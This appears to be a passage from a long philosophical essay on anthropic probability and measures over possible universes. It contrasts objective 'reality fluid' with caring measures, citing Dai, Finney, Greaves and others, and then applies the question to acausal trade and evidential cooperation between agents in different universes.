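He thought that sampling observers seems natural only because nobody has been able to copy minds. Without copying, an agent's own measure changes in proportion to the measure of the outcomes it affects, so the agent can use either to make decisions. That proportionality no longer holds when the scientist makes copies.

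Finney suggested letting the copies live apart for hours or days. They would become 91 different people, and he found it compelling that you should then think you were probably one of the larger group. But you would still make the guess that helps your family. Finney concluded that the thought experiment was flawed, because people would ignore the 0.91 probability even when most of them accept it. Dai saw this as a reason to drop the probability: "we end up ignoring it, so why bother?"

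Dai later reposted his argument in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, where a reader questioned the figure of 0.91. Specifying one of the 91 copies takes about 6.5 extra bits, so the universal distribution should still give 0 a probability of 0.1. As with the 1,000 people, the copies split their universe's weight equally, so all 91 together weigh as much as the single copy in each of the other universes.

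That is correct if the shortest program first finds the scientist's computer and then picks a copy from it. If the program instead goes straight to a position in space, each copy has its own address, which may be no longer than the address of a lone copy. The 91 copies together then have 91 times the weight of a lone copy, and the answer is 0.91 again. That agrees with *Summary of UDASSA*, where copies add measure.

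The guess is the same whether the probability is 0.91 or 0.1, because answering that the die didn't land on 0 supports the family in nine universes out of ten.

Another reader defended the higher figure by separating two questions. The first is what you will see when the scientist shows you the die, and the answer could be 0 with a probability of 91%. The second is which guess is more likely to help your family. For that question the relevant probability of 0 is 10%, and your family would use the same figure. Youness Ayaita had made a similar point in the 2007 discussion, saying that "What will I experience next?" is a common question but not the only one that matters. This is a good defence of UDASSA as a theory of what to expect, but on this view someone choosing for the sake of their family should use a different number.

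### When the copies are the outcome

Stathis Papaioannou pointed out that the problem changes if you want a selfish reward, or if the scientist copies your family too. Suppose each copy gets a pleasant hour for guessing correctly and the family gets nothing. If every copy's hour counts equally, guessing 0 is now better, because it produces 91 pleasant hours in one universe, while the other guess produces one hour in each of nine universes.

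The choice of program was irrelevant to the family's support, but here it determines which guess is better, because the outcomes are now the copies' experiences and the program affects their measure. If the program finds the computer first, the 91 copies together have the weight of one copy. Guessing 0 then yields one unit of weighted pleasure and guessing otherwise yields nine, so the agent should guess that the die didn't land on 0.

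Even a selfish agent may care about more than the measure of its experiences. Dai gave Nelson the example of a bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads, you are vaporized. If it lands tails, someone doubles your measure by copying your brain and keeping the copy synchronized with yours. Accepting the bet leaves your expected measure unchanged, because you have a half chance of doubling it and a half chance of losing it all, so an agent that valued only the measure of its future experience would be indifferent. Dai considered this a mistake, because most people want to survive and would gain nothing they could notice from the synchronized copy. Nelson admitted that he had no answer.

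An agent therefore needs to know the measure of the outcomes that its decision affects. Its own measure matters only when the experiences of its instances are among those outcomes and the agent values those experiences by their measure. In the second part of his 2007 argument, Dai further concluded that an agent that only compares outcomes does not need the objective measure required by theories based on picking observers at random.

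## Is the measure a fact about reality or a matter of what one cares about?

Dai's doubts about an objective measure went back to December 2001. In *relevance of the real measure*, he asked the "everything" list to suppose that only two universes are possible, A with a measure of 0.9 and B with a measure of 0.1. Their histories match until an experiment that comes out differently in each. Before the experiment, someone offers you an even $10 bet on A's result, so you would win $10 in A and lose $10 in B.

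The usual calculation favours the bet, because 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 is $8. But it assumes you care about each universe in proportion to its measure. Someone who cares only about B would refuse, and Dai thought this would be rational even if A had a measure of 1 and B a measure of 0, because B would still exist as a piece of mathematics and you might care what happens in it.

An objective measure is a fact about how real each universe is, and people who believe in such a measure often call it "reality fluid". A caring measure describes how much an agent cares about each universe, so it is part of the agent's preferences.

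### The exchange with Finney

Finney replied that if a universe contains a physical system that matches your state of mind, your chance of experiencing what happens to that system next is proportional to the universe's measure. Without this link, he argued, the theory that all universes exist would predict nothing. He compared the person who cares only about B with someone in a single universe who bets on an outcome with a 10% chance because it is the only one he cares about. The bet is "rational in a certain sense", but the bettor will usually lose his money.

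Dai thought the comparison failed. In a single universe, people who prepare only for unlikely outcomes soon die out. In the multiverse, people who care only about A or only about B do very well in the universe they care about and badly in the other, so evolution can't favor either group. Pointing out that most people end up caring about A doesn't help, because "most" means most by measure, and whether measure matters is the point in dispute.

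Finney answered that each of us is more likely to find ourselves in a high-measure world, because "that is what measure means". He argued that labeling one simulated world 0.9 and another 0.1 would not affect anyone's life in either, so a measure must be more than a label. Running the first simulation nine times as often might make its inhabitants' experiences more likely, but he found that assumption as arbitrary as simply postulating that higher measure makes experiences more likely. Dai replied that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs either, and that it wasn't obvious why they should care nine times as much about a world because someone had run it more often.

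Finney's example is also a problem for his own side, because if a real difference in measure is as invisible from the inside as a label, nobody in either world can find out which measure theirs has. Matolcsi later made a similar point, that you could walk across a room without noticing anything even if the far side had much less reality fluid than the near side.

Finney and Dai also disagreed about whether experience is what matters. Finney's link gives you a reason to favour A only if you care about what you are likely to experience. Dai thought that people who cared about nothing else would endlessly re-run simulations of their favourite experiences. He pointed out that people write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see. He therefore proposed that all possible universes exist but that there is no objective measure over them. Each person's utility function would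 contain a measure, which he called "an arbitrary and subjective choice", and people would use a theory of everything to work out how to act given that choice. For example, someone who cares about universes in proportion to the speed prior, which gives little weight to slow computations, should act as if large-scale quantum computing were impossible.

### Four things a probability could be

Eight years later, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai compared four interpretations that he had held or considered.

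| What exists | What a probability measures | Dai's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | Belief about which world is real | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and we were lucky to get one with life |
| All possible worlds | Belief about which world I am in | I have no initial reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| All possible worlds, some more real than others | How real each world is | The distribution of reality seems arbitrary, and we know nothing about what determines it |
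| All possible worlds | How much I care about each world | This also seems arbitrary, but perhaps values are allowed to be |

Each of the first three views has an attraction. The first fits how people talk about a coin under a cup. The coin has landed on one side, but they don't know which. The second keeps this ordinary kind of ignorance and explains why a world with life exists without relying on luck. The third could explain why we see an orderly world, if orderly worlds are more real.

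Dai objects to all of them because the weights an agent starts with, before it has observed anything, ought to represent total ignorance, yet any particular set of weights contains information. Someone who examined a universal distribution could work out which universal machine it came from, and Dai asked, "Where did that information come from?" Answering that it came from our genes, which evolution has adapted to the world, raises the same question about evolution, which must have had starting weights too if it has been learning about the world.

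He leaned towards the fourth interpretation because nobody expects preferences to follow from ignorance. It also suits an updateless agent, whose weights stay the same whatever it observes. The drawback is that how much each universe matters becomes another unsolved problem about values, and it may never have an answer.

A measure could be arbitrary and still be objective, because the world might contain arbitrary facts, as it does if nothing explains the constants of physics. But its arbitrariness would make it hard to see how anyone could discover it.

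### Caring about worlds that nobody runs

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, took the fourth interpretation further in a 2014 dialogue. One speaker describes a simulation of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Creatures evolve on the grid and build a civilization, and one of them invents a device that could destroy it. The listener hopes the creatures will survive.

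The first speaker then removes the usual reasons for caring. The project becomes secret, so the listener will never learn what happened. Then the researchers cancel the simulation, and finally it turns out that nobody ever ran it. The listener still hopes the creatures survive, because the outcome of the rules is a mathematical fact whether or not a computer works it out. The hope weakens only when the listener learns that the rules take millions of bits to describe, because the listener finds life more beautiful and more important when it arises from something simple.

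Garrabrant denied that some worlds exist more than others, or that "existence" adds anything to the mathematics. The best feature of his view is that it doesn't require people to live differently. Someone who cares most about simple worlds will prepare for orderly futures, because doing so helps in those worlds. Garrabrant asked what more there could be to expecting an orderly future than preparing for it in this way.

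He has more trouble explaining why we see a simple world in the first place. He replied that calling this unlikely presupposes a measure of how likely worlds are. An objective measure that favours simple worlds seems to do better, since it implies that we should have expected order. But this explains the order only if we have some other reason to think simple worlds are more real, because a measure chosen to fit the order we see merely restates that observation.

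Readers raised two further objections. One was that it is unclear how anyone could have come to have such preferences, since evolution fits animals to their own surroundings, not to every possible world weighted by simplicity. Garrabrant answered that preferences about worlds we can't affect don't change what we do, so evolution had no reason to remove them. This answer works for an agent whose choices matter only in worlds that match its observations, but not for an updateless agent, which may pay Omega $100 for the sake of a world that its evidence rules out.

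The other reader accepted that people like simple theories, which are easier to remember and use, but saw little reason to care less about someone because the physics of their world is complicated.

### Equal care for every tape

Dai suggested meeting this last objection by caring about all programs equally. There are infinitely many of them, so he treated each as an endless tape of zeros and ones. Half of his care goes to tapes that start with 0 and half to tapes that start with 1, and each share is halved again in the same way at every later bit.

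Suppose a machine produces universe X whenever its tape begins with 0110, whatever follows, and produces universe Y only when the tape begins with a particular ten-bit string. If we care about every tape equally, X receives 1/16 of our care and Y receives 1/1,024. People in X get 64 times as much care as people in Y because a larger share of the tapes produces X. Caring about tapes equally therefore gives the universal distribution, even if we have no preference for simplicity.

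This is an attractive result, but it depends on the language of the tapes and the measure used to compare them. As a reader pointed out, another machine might produce Y from the four-bit opening, which would change the weights. Counting the tapes can't establish that X has more, because there are infinitely many of each kind, and we can pair them off exactly by swapping the openings and leaving the rest of each tape alone. Halving the care at each bit is a natural way to compare infinite groups, but it is itself a measure. Garrabrant shared Dai's intuition about equal care, but he wouldn't say that X has more copies, because he recognized no measure except the one he assigned.

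### The wishful-thinking measure

If people may choose their weights, it seems they could choose comfortable ones. A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* observed that the weights scientists use allow horrible things to happen to him, such as being killed. He asked why he shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which favours worlds where everything goes the way he wants.

For example, suppose a $1 lottery ticket has one chance in ten million of winning $1 million. The ticket is worth 10 cents by the usual weights. If you instead put half your care on the worlds where it wins, it is worth $500,000, and spending your savings on tickets would be rational.

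Dai replied that a caring measure expresses values you already have. You shouldn't change your weights to raise the total, just as you don't change your utility function to give every outcome infinite value. If you care about your family in the worlds where the ticket loses, giving those worlds less weight doesn't feed them.

The reader objected that there are infinitely many worlds in which he gets what he wants without trying, and asked why he should worry about the difficult ones. There are also worlds where success depends on how much of your skin you cover with red paint, he said, and worlds where past patterns are always misleading. Dai asked whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if he saw a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, he already cared more about simple worlds. The reader called this "a good point" but still thought there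 was a question about what he would actually experience, noting that he had tried wishing for things when he was younger and it hadn't worked.

Dai's reply works against someone who wants to change their weights for convenience, but not against someone who sincerely cares only about the worlds where they win the lottery. On Dai's view, such a person makes no mistake. Matolcsi accepts this consequence. He would advise someone who cared only about worlds with a teapot floating in the asteroid belt to reflect, but he could not prove them wrong. The lottery question also doesn't distinguish between the two views, because someone who believes in an objective measure would keep their money too.

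An objective measure doesn't by itself rule out wishful thinking. In Dai's first example, everyone agrees that A has nine times the measure of B, but one person still cares only about B. To call that person irrational, we need a further principle that a rational agent cares about worlds in proportion to how real they are.

### Caring about quantum branches

The philosopher Hilary Greaves defended a principle of this kind for quantum mechanics in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003). In Everett's many-worlds interpretation, each possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Quantum theory assigns each branch a number called its amplitude, and under the Born rule, physicists use the square of the amplitude's size as a probability. If the squares for two results are 0.9 and 0.1 but both results are certain to occur, it is unclear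 what is 90% likely.

Greaves argued that a well-informed person about to make the measurement has nothing to be uncertain about, because she knows that a different successor will see each result. But she has the same reason to care about all her successors as we have to care about our one future self. Greaves proposed that she should care about them in proportion to the squared amplitudes of their branches, so the "probabilities" in her decisions measure how much she cares about each one. The proposal resembles Dai's, except that Greaves holds that rationality requires these weights, so a person who cared only about the 0.1 branch would be irrational.

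Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had tried to prove such a requirement from the axioms of decision theory. Their proof assumes that an agent betting on a quantum measurement is indifferent to how the measurement is carried out, as long as the quantum state, the property measured and the rewards are the same. Greaves thought this assumption was hard to justify for someone who isn't uncertain about the outcome. She therefore accepted the squared-amplitude rule as a basic principle of rational action, and used the proof only to illustrate that accepting the rule is coherent.

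Greaves's principle also addresses Finney's worry about prediction. If every sequence of results occurs in some branch, no experiment can contradict the theory, so it is unclear how experiments could support it. Scientists judge an ordinary theory of chance by whether it made the observed results probable. Greaves thought that weights of care could replace probabilities in this test, on an account of evidence that she called plausible but not self-evident.

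Other philosophers treat squared amplitudes as objective probabilities. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) adopts this view and suggests that it could explain why beliefs should match objective chances, using weaker assumptions than a single-outcome theory needs. According to *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026), David Papineau defended the view by arguing that its critics demand more of it than any other account of physical chance provides. In *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, Ridley (2025) finds the recent accounts inadequate. He thinks they still don't explain what probability means when everything happens or why it should equal the squared amplitude.

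The case for an objective measure is much stronger for quantum branches than for programs. Amplitudes are already part of quantum theory, they have physical effects when branches interfere, and their squared magnitudes match the frequencies in our experiments. The claim that every computation exists gives no such weights until someone picks a universal machine. So there could be an objective measure over the branches of one quantum universe but none over all programs.

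### Adding everything up

Elias Schmied proposed a way to avoid the choice in *PSA* (2026). He disliked objective simplicity measures because they give more weight to people who are easier to find. He found caring measures "a bit unmotivated" because he thought probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on what we want. His "measureless approach" would add up the occurrences of each possible next experience across all computations, then divide by the total. If the sums worked, they would give probabilities without a measure.

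Such sums are infinite, and the usual arithmetic of infinity is too coarse for them, because it makes 1 + 1 + 1 + … equal to 2 + 2 + 2 + …. Schmied took inspiration from *Evaluating the Infinite*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) instead used the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers as well as the ordinary ones. Ord represents an infinite sum by its sequence of running totals and writes ω for the sequence 1, 2, 3, ….

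| Sum | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 1, 2, 3, … | ω |
| 2 + 2 + 2 + … | 2, 4, 6, … | 2ω |
| 0 + 1 + 1 + … | 0, 1, 2, … | ω − 1 |
| 1 + 2 + 3 + … | 1, 3, 6, … | ω(ω + 1)/2 |

Doubling everyone's happiness now doubles the total, and taking one unit of happiness from one person lowers the total by one, so rescuing one person can improve an infinite world.

Some infinite sums have no definite value without a further choice. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. The sum is infinitely large and positive if we go by the odd-numbered totals, and infinitely large and negative if we go by the even-numbered ones. An ultrafilter is a rule that settles all such cases by specifying which sets of positions count. Nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter in a finite description, so Ord accepts a claim about a sum as definitely true only if it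 holds for every ultrafilter.

The order of the terms is a greater problem for Schmied. Suppose it rains next in infinitely many computations that contain you and stays dry in infinitely many others. The rainy share of the total depends on the order in which we list the computations, as with the even and odd numbers, and computations have no natural order like that of moments in time. Ord's method needs a special point from which to start adding even for infinite space, and he couldn't see how to apply it to a set of people with no positions.

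Schmied acknowledges this problem. He suggests that the only principled order may be one that a universal machine provides, in which case some preference for simplicity might return, perhaps with its old difficulties. The problem of choosing a machine would then return too, because the order would serve as a measure.

He doesn't think dependence on order is a defect in itself. Rearranging an infinite list amounts to pairing its members off with one another, and Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, argued that we should stop expecting such pairings to preserve size. A commenter answered with two streams of value:

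- 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …
- −1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3, …

The running totals are 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0 and so on for the first stream, and −1, 0, −2, 0, −3, 0 and so on for the second. With an ultrafilter that counts the even positions, both streams are worth zero. Adding a 0 to the start of each stream moves every total one place later and makes the first stream infinitely better than the second. Adding the same empty moment to both options shouldn't make that much difference.

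Another reader objected that counting can't replace probability even for a biased coin, which has two outcomes with unequal chances. Schmied replied that he would add up whole universes and leave the weights inside a quantum universe to quantum mechanics. His position is consistent, but it keeps a measure within each universe, whereas the universal distribution treats both levels the same way.

### Asking for the exact bet

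Matolcsi would keep weights but give up probabilities for questions like these. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), he considers a friend who assigns a 50% chance to Bigfoot being in the next room. He doesn't accept that this estimate is a matter of taste, like a favourite flavour of ice cream. But he can't refute it with a formal prior, because Bigfoot is likely under the prior defined by some universal machine.

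He next tries to define probabilities by betting. If you would bet on rain at odds that imply a 30% chance but not at odds that imply 40%, your probability lies between them. He tests this definition on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets each waking. Every time she wakes, she can bet on heads.

| What Beauty bets for | Her implied probability of heads |
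|---|---|
| Money | 1/3 |
| Chocolate, if eating it twice and forgetting is twice as good as eating it once | 1/3 |
| Chocolate, if the second time adds nothing | about 0.38 |
| A happy planet far away | 1/3 |

When Beauty bets money at each awakening, she breaks even if she wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails, because she loses twice after tails. These odds imply a probability of 1/3 for heads. With chocolate, she compares getting a piece if the coin landed heads with getting one if a random number falls below *p*. If a second piece adds no value, the bet on heads is worth a one-half chance of having any chocolate. The random number gives her one try after heads and two after tails, so it matches that chance when *p* is about 0.38. Beauty's "probability" of heads therefore depends on how she values experiences she has forgotten.

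Money is a poor prize in other cases. If you won ten dollars for predicting hyperinflation, it would buy very little. Matolcsi prefers to imagine bets whose prize is a happy planet far from Earth. But for a bet on whether we live in a simulation, we must first specify whether the planet would be inside the simulation or outside it.

Matolcsi concludes that probabilities are useful for everyday questions such as rain, but for questions about copies and universes he asks what the exact bet or decision is. One reader replied that flaws in particular definitions don't discredit the concept, and that how likely something is differs from which bets pay off. The reader is right that Matolcsi hasn't shown the concept to be empty. His advice is still sound for making choices, and Dai's game with the ten-sided die supports it. In that game, the best guess depended on whether the reward went to the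 family or to the copies, and one probability could not serve for both.

But stating the bet doesn't remove the need for weights. Someone who knows exactly what an action would do in every universe still has to decide how much each universe counts.

### Where the two sides would act differently

In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi treats how to weight worlds as part of his values. His starting weights are unusual in that he gives only about 0.1% of his care to worlds because they are mathematically simple. He divides the rest among many other collections, such as the most dramatic worlds, the best ones and the worst ones.

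Matolcsi nevertheless ends up living much like anyone else. The most dramatic worlds might have dragons that defy gravity, and objects in them need not all fall at the same rate. Someone who sees objects obeying simple laws probably has little influence over such worlds. Matolcsi estimates, using numbers he admits are made up, that about 99% of his influence over what he cares about is in the simple worlds. If that is roughly right, people with very different caring measures will mostly agree about what to do, as long as their choices matter only in worlds that look like ours.

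More generally, the two sides can agree because expected utility multiplies each weight by a value, and only the product affects the choice. Suppose one person thinks A is nine times as real as B and values a dollar equally in both. Another thinks A and B are equally real but cares nine times as much about a dollar in A. Both people will accept the same bets, carry umbrellas on the same days and give Omega the same answer, so nobody could tell their views apart by watching them.

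A person who treats the measure as a fact and one who treats it as a matter of what they care about can act differently when they learn something new about it. If someone proved that the speed prior is the true measure of reality, a person trying to follow the true measure would have to care less about universes that are slow to compute. Dai considered this case in 2001, when he asked why he should care about universes in proportion to the speed prior even if a Great Programmer had used the corresponding method to run them all. A person who treats the measure as a fact also has a reason to pay for research into it, while Dai would do better to spend the money on working out what he values.

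The complaint that updateless agents never correct a bad prior assumes that the weights are beliefs about reality. If the weights instead describe what S cares about, S is doing what it wants. Its programmer may regret building it that way, but would then be objecting to S's values.

The sides may also disagree about the giant obelisks. If being easier to describe really makes people more real, the obelisks do some good. Matolcsi treats the weights as preferences, so he can decline to count this as a benefit.

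Matolcsi uses the same freedom on a puzzle about physics. Two theories seem equally plausible, and both describe a million worlds. The first implies that all of them can support life, while the second implies that only one can, without predicting which. A rule that favours theories with more observers like us makes the second theory about a million times less likely than the first. Matolcsi gives some weight to improving the average life in the case where the second theory is true, however few lives there are. With his illustrative weights, he would bet as if that theory had a probability of about 8%. That seems more reasonable than one in a million, but it depends on weights he chose partly because their results seemed reasonable.

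If the measure is a fact, two people who assign different measures can't both be right, and a better argument might settle the matter, but if it is a preference, they may agree on every fact and still choose differently. For example, if one person cares only about universe A and another only about universe B, they can make Dai's even bet with each other. The first wins $10 in A, the second wins $10 in B, and each considers the deal pure profit. If both valued money equally in the two universes and accepted 0.9 and 0.1 as the true measures, neither would bet on B at even odds.

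## How does the measure change what agents in different universes should trade?

Two people who care about different universes can both benefit from Dai's even bet. Agents who live in different universes might also benefit each other, although they can never communicate or check what the other did. In this kind of cooperation, called acausal trade, neither agent can causally affect the other, and each decides what to do by reasoning about what the other would do.

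Suppose Ada lives in universe A and wants as much music as possible to exist, wherever it is. Ben lives in universe B and feels the same way about gardens. Ada can give up 4 units of music in A to create 8 units of gardens there, and Ben can give up 4 units of gardens in B to create 8 units of music there. If Ada gives A a weight of m and B a weight of 1 − m, she loses 4m and gains 8(1 − m) from the swap. If both weight the universes equally, each loses 2 and gains 4, for a net gain of 2.

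But Ada can't cause Ben to give. Whatever he chooses, she is 2 better off if she keeps her music, and the same is true for him. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and two agents who consider only what they cause will both refuse to give.

### Cooperating without contact

One way out relies on prediction. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes agents who reach and enforce a deal by simulating each other. Ada would proceed in three steps:

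1. She works out that a universe like B exists, that someone like Ben lives there, and what he wants.
2. She predicts how Ben decides, and finds that he gives only if he predicts that she will.
3. She gives, because a policy of refusing would lead Ben to refuse too.

Two FairBots cooperate in much the same way, using proofs instead of simulations. Treutlein thinks only superhuman AI systems could do this with agents in other universes.

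The other way relies on similarity. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) introduced it with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter. Anyone who answers "C" adds $2 to the payoff of each of the others, and anyone who answers "D" adds $5 to their own. If everyone answers D, each gets $5, and if everyone answers C, each gets $38. Because they think alike, someone who answers C has some reason to expect the others to do so too. The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. If your answering C raises each other person's probability of answering C by p, you gain $38 × p on average and give up $5, so answering C is worthwhile when p is above about 13%.

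Oesterheld argued that a large universe puts us in the same position as these players, because it contains agents who think about such choices as we do but want different things. If Ada gives, she has evidence that they give too, and some of them will be making music. This idea is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). According to the FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2024), someone engaged in acausal trade usually wants to verify that the other agent is cooperating, but someone engaged in ECL doesn't.

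The agents Ada helps also don't have to be the ones who help her. In another of Oesterheld's games, six people stand in a circle, and each can either take $2 or have $5 go to the next person. Nobody can repay the person who gave to them, but if they all reason alike, they will all give, and each will get $5 instead of $2.

The two kinds of cooperation are hard to separate in practice. Ben is similar to Ada but not a copy of her, so to judge what he would do if she gave, she has to think through his decision, which depends on his view of hers. For this reason, Treutlein sees no principled distinction between the two kinds.

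### Where the weights come in

Oesterheld derived a rule for when to help. Suppose *n* agents always make the same choice, and each can benefit either itself or *k* of the others, picked at random. If they all help, each agent can expect help from *n* × *k*/*n* = *k* others. Helping is therefore better when *k* times the benefit to another agent is more than the benefit to oneself. In Ada's case *k* is 1, so helping is better because the benefit to another agent, 8, is more than the benefit to herself, 4.

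This rule counts every agent equally, which works only if there are finitely many of them. Oesterheld and Treutlein both assume there are, and both expect their conclusions to hold in an infinite universe. But an agent who believes that every computation exists has to weight agents by a measure instead of counting them equally, because of the infinite-lottery problem.

Treutlein's model already has a place for one. He sorts agents into types according to what they want and what they can do. He then writes p(t′ | t) for the probability that an agent of type t gives to the inhabitants of any other universe being of type t′. When there are many universes, an agent of type t gains from a deal if

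Σ p(t′ | t) × (gain from type t′) > p(t | t) × (loss from type t)

where the sum covers all the other types. The loss has a weight because Ada isn't the only one who pays. If she gives, so does everyone like her, and each of them gives up music that she would have valued.

With two types, the formula becomes 8(1 − m) > 4m, so Ada gains only if m is below 2/3. Treutlein's weights are the beliefs agents hold after learning their own type, whereas an updateless agent would use the weights it started with.

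The universal distribution makes the trade very sensitive to program length. If the programs for A and B are equally long, m is 1/2 and Ada gains 2. If B's program is one bit longer, A has twice the weight of B, so m is 2/3 and she gains nothing. If B's program is two bits longer, m is 4/5 and she loses 1.6.

If Ben uses the same measure, he has no such complaint, because he gives up something in his own universe, which has little weight, and gets something in a universe that has a lot.

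| Ada's weight on A | Ben's weight on B | Ada's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 1/5 | −1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

In the first three rows, Ada and Ben share a measure, and their gains always add up to 4. When B's program is two bits longer, the even swap no longer suits both, but Ada can offer to give less. If she gives up 1 unit of music to create 2 units of gardens while Ben gives the full amount, each gains 0.8. With a shared measure, there are always terms that suit both sides, although the gains shrink as one universe's weight decreases. If B's program is ten bits longer, Ada would give about a thousandth of the original amount and each would gain about 0.004.

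### When the agents use different measures

The last two rows of the table are possible only if Ada and Ben use different measures. If each puts 0.9 on their own universe, the swap gives each of them 8 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.9 = −2.8. If each puts 0.9 on the other's universe, it gives each of them 8 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 6.8.

If both agents favour their own universe strongly enough, no change in the terms will make the trade acceptable to both. Suppose we measure this home bias in bits, so that an agent with a bias of one bit gives its own universe twice the weight of the other. In this example, terms that suit both agents exist only if their biases add up to less than two bits. When the agents share a measure, one agent's bias is the negative of the other's, so the total is zero. When each puts 0.9 on its own universe, each has a bias of about 3.2 bits, and the total of about 6.3 is well over the limit.

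The choice of universal machine matters because each agent might naturally choose one that describes its own physics briefly. If each agent's machine then needs 20 more bits to describe the other's universe than its own, they can trade only if each creates more than about a million units for the other for every unit it gives up. Such rates may exist. In *Universes can specialize*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2026) argues that universes with very different physics will be good at producing very different things, so the gains from trade are "astronomical". Whether those gains are large enough depends on how much the agents' machines differ, and nothing limits that difference in advance.

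A difference between measures can also make a trade worthwhile that otherwise wouldn't be. In Oesterheld's example of the Maximizer Monarchs, a queen in one universe wants only paperclips and a king in another wants only staples. Each has 100 tons of steel. Steel used for staples can't be used for paperclips, so they gain nothing from a swap if they weigh the universes equally. But if each monarch puts 0.9 on the other's universe, the queen values 100 tons of paperclips at 10 in her own universe and 90 in the king's, and the king likewise values staples more in the queen's universe. Each should then use all their steel to make what the other wants. Stein-Perlman mentions disagreements about the weights of universes as a possible but secondary source of trade.

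Treutlein's model doesn't cover this case, because its agents share a prior and differ only in what they have learned since. When there are many interchangeable universes, being a music-lover is, if anything, evidence that music-lovers are common. Two equally common types can therefore each put at most about half their weight on the other. Treutlein left agents with different priors to later research and was unsure how well ECL would work among them.

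The model shows how quickly trade declines as agents favour their own type more. In one version, each agent divides its resources between the two goods, and an agent's utility is the square root of what its good receives in each universe. The table gives the results when each agent needs extra bits to describe the other's universe.

| Extra bits | Weight on the other universe | Share of resources each gives | Gain compared with no trade |
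|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 20% | 12% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Trade never stops completely here, because the giver loses almost nothing by making the first small gift. But beyond the first bit or so, each further bit cuts the gain to about a quarter of its previous size. Stuart Armstrong called this the "double decrease", because Ada cares less about what Ben makes for her and Ben also makes less of it. The decline is slower if returns diminish faster, as when each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility.

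Agents can make a deal without agreeing on their starting weights. Ada can see that the swap is good by Ben's weights and by her own, as two people with different tastes can exchange lunches. But she has to know Ben's measure as well as his values. With caring measures, both get what they want, but if the measure is a fact, they can't both be right to expect 6.8, because their true gains add up to only 4.

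### Which values does the trade favour?

Some people draw a strong moral conclusion from ECL. A comment on *Acausal normalcy* argues that there is "one optimal compromise morality", which depends on how values are distributed across the universe. On this view, a person's own values are one sample among countless others, so they should barely influence what that person does.

The argument for this starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a compromise ranks one option at least as high as another whenever everyone likes it at least as much, then the compromise must amount to maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Treutlein shows that all the agents must maximize the same weighted sum, because otherwise they could change the deal to help some of them and harm nobody. Oesterheld argues that nobody should give their own values extra weight in this sum, since others who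 reason alike would do the same and everyone would lose some of the gains. He adds that values with more holders or more resources behind them should perhaps get a larger share, or their holders would have little reason to take part.

Widely held values also have the advantage that a single good can satisfy many agents at once. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. If ten types of agent all value gardens, the 8 units Ada creates count ten times in the compromise. Emery Cooper, whom Stein-Perlman consulted, expects goods that appeal to several value systems to be very important in such trade.

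If there are infinitely many agents, "widely held" has no meaning without a measure. Suppose garden-lovers live only in universe B and music-lovers only in universe A. Gardens are the majority taste if B's program is even one bit shorter than A's, and which program is shorter can depend on the choice of machine.

If everyone accepted the universal distribution, it would favour the values of agents who live in simply described universes and are easy to find there. These values don't have to be simple. People with complicated tastes could evolve in a universe with very short laws, and a desire for nothing but paperclips might be rare even though it takes few words to state. A value's simplicity helps only if it shortens the programs that contain the agents who hold it.

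With caring measures, the compromise may not favor the same values in every universe, because each agent's utility already includes how much it cares about each one. Ada lives in universe A and values music, and Ben lives in B and values gardens. If each gives a weight of 0.9 to the other's universe, the weighted sum of their utilities recommends filling A with gardens and B with music. If each gives 0.9 to their own, the same sum recommends that A keep its music and B its gardens. The recommendation for A depends on who cares about A, not on which value is more common overall.

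An agent can also be left out of the trade. If nobody else gives any weight to Ben's universe, they don't value anything he makes there, so he has nothing to offer. And if Ben cares only about his own universe, nobody elsewhere can do anything for him. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a species that is excellent at decision theory but cares only about Namuhs, whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics. We can't help them, so they have no part in the compromise. Lukas Finnveden similarly notes, in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), that the argument assumes the people involved care about what happens beyond the region they can affect. When a reader of *Universes can specialize* could not see how he would benefit from goods that nobody can send here, Stein-Perlman agreed that the basic case depends on caring about other universes.

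### Are real agents similar enough?

When Hofstadter ran a version of his game with friends and colleagues, 14 of the 20 defected. One reasoned that nothing he did would affect anybody else. Oesterheld cites the experiment and concludes that people who take such arguments seriously probably don't correlate strongly with the average person.

He thinks the size of the universe makes up for this. If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect ten million more of them to do so. He also considers agents who do the opposite of what you do, as Lisa does the opposite of Roz. He expects few of them, since he sees no reason evolution would produce such minds. Their number also has a mathematical limit, because two agents who each do the opposite of a third must do the same as each other.

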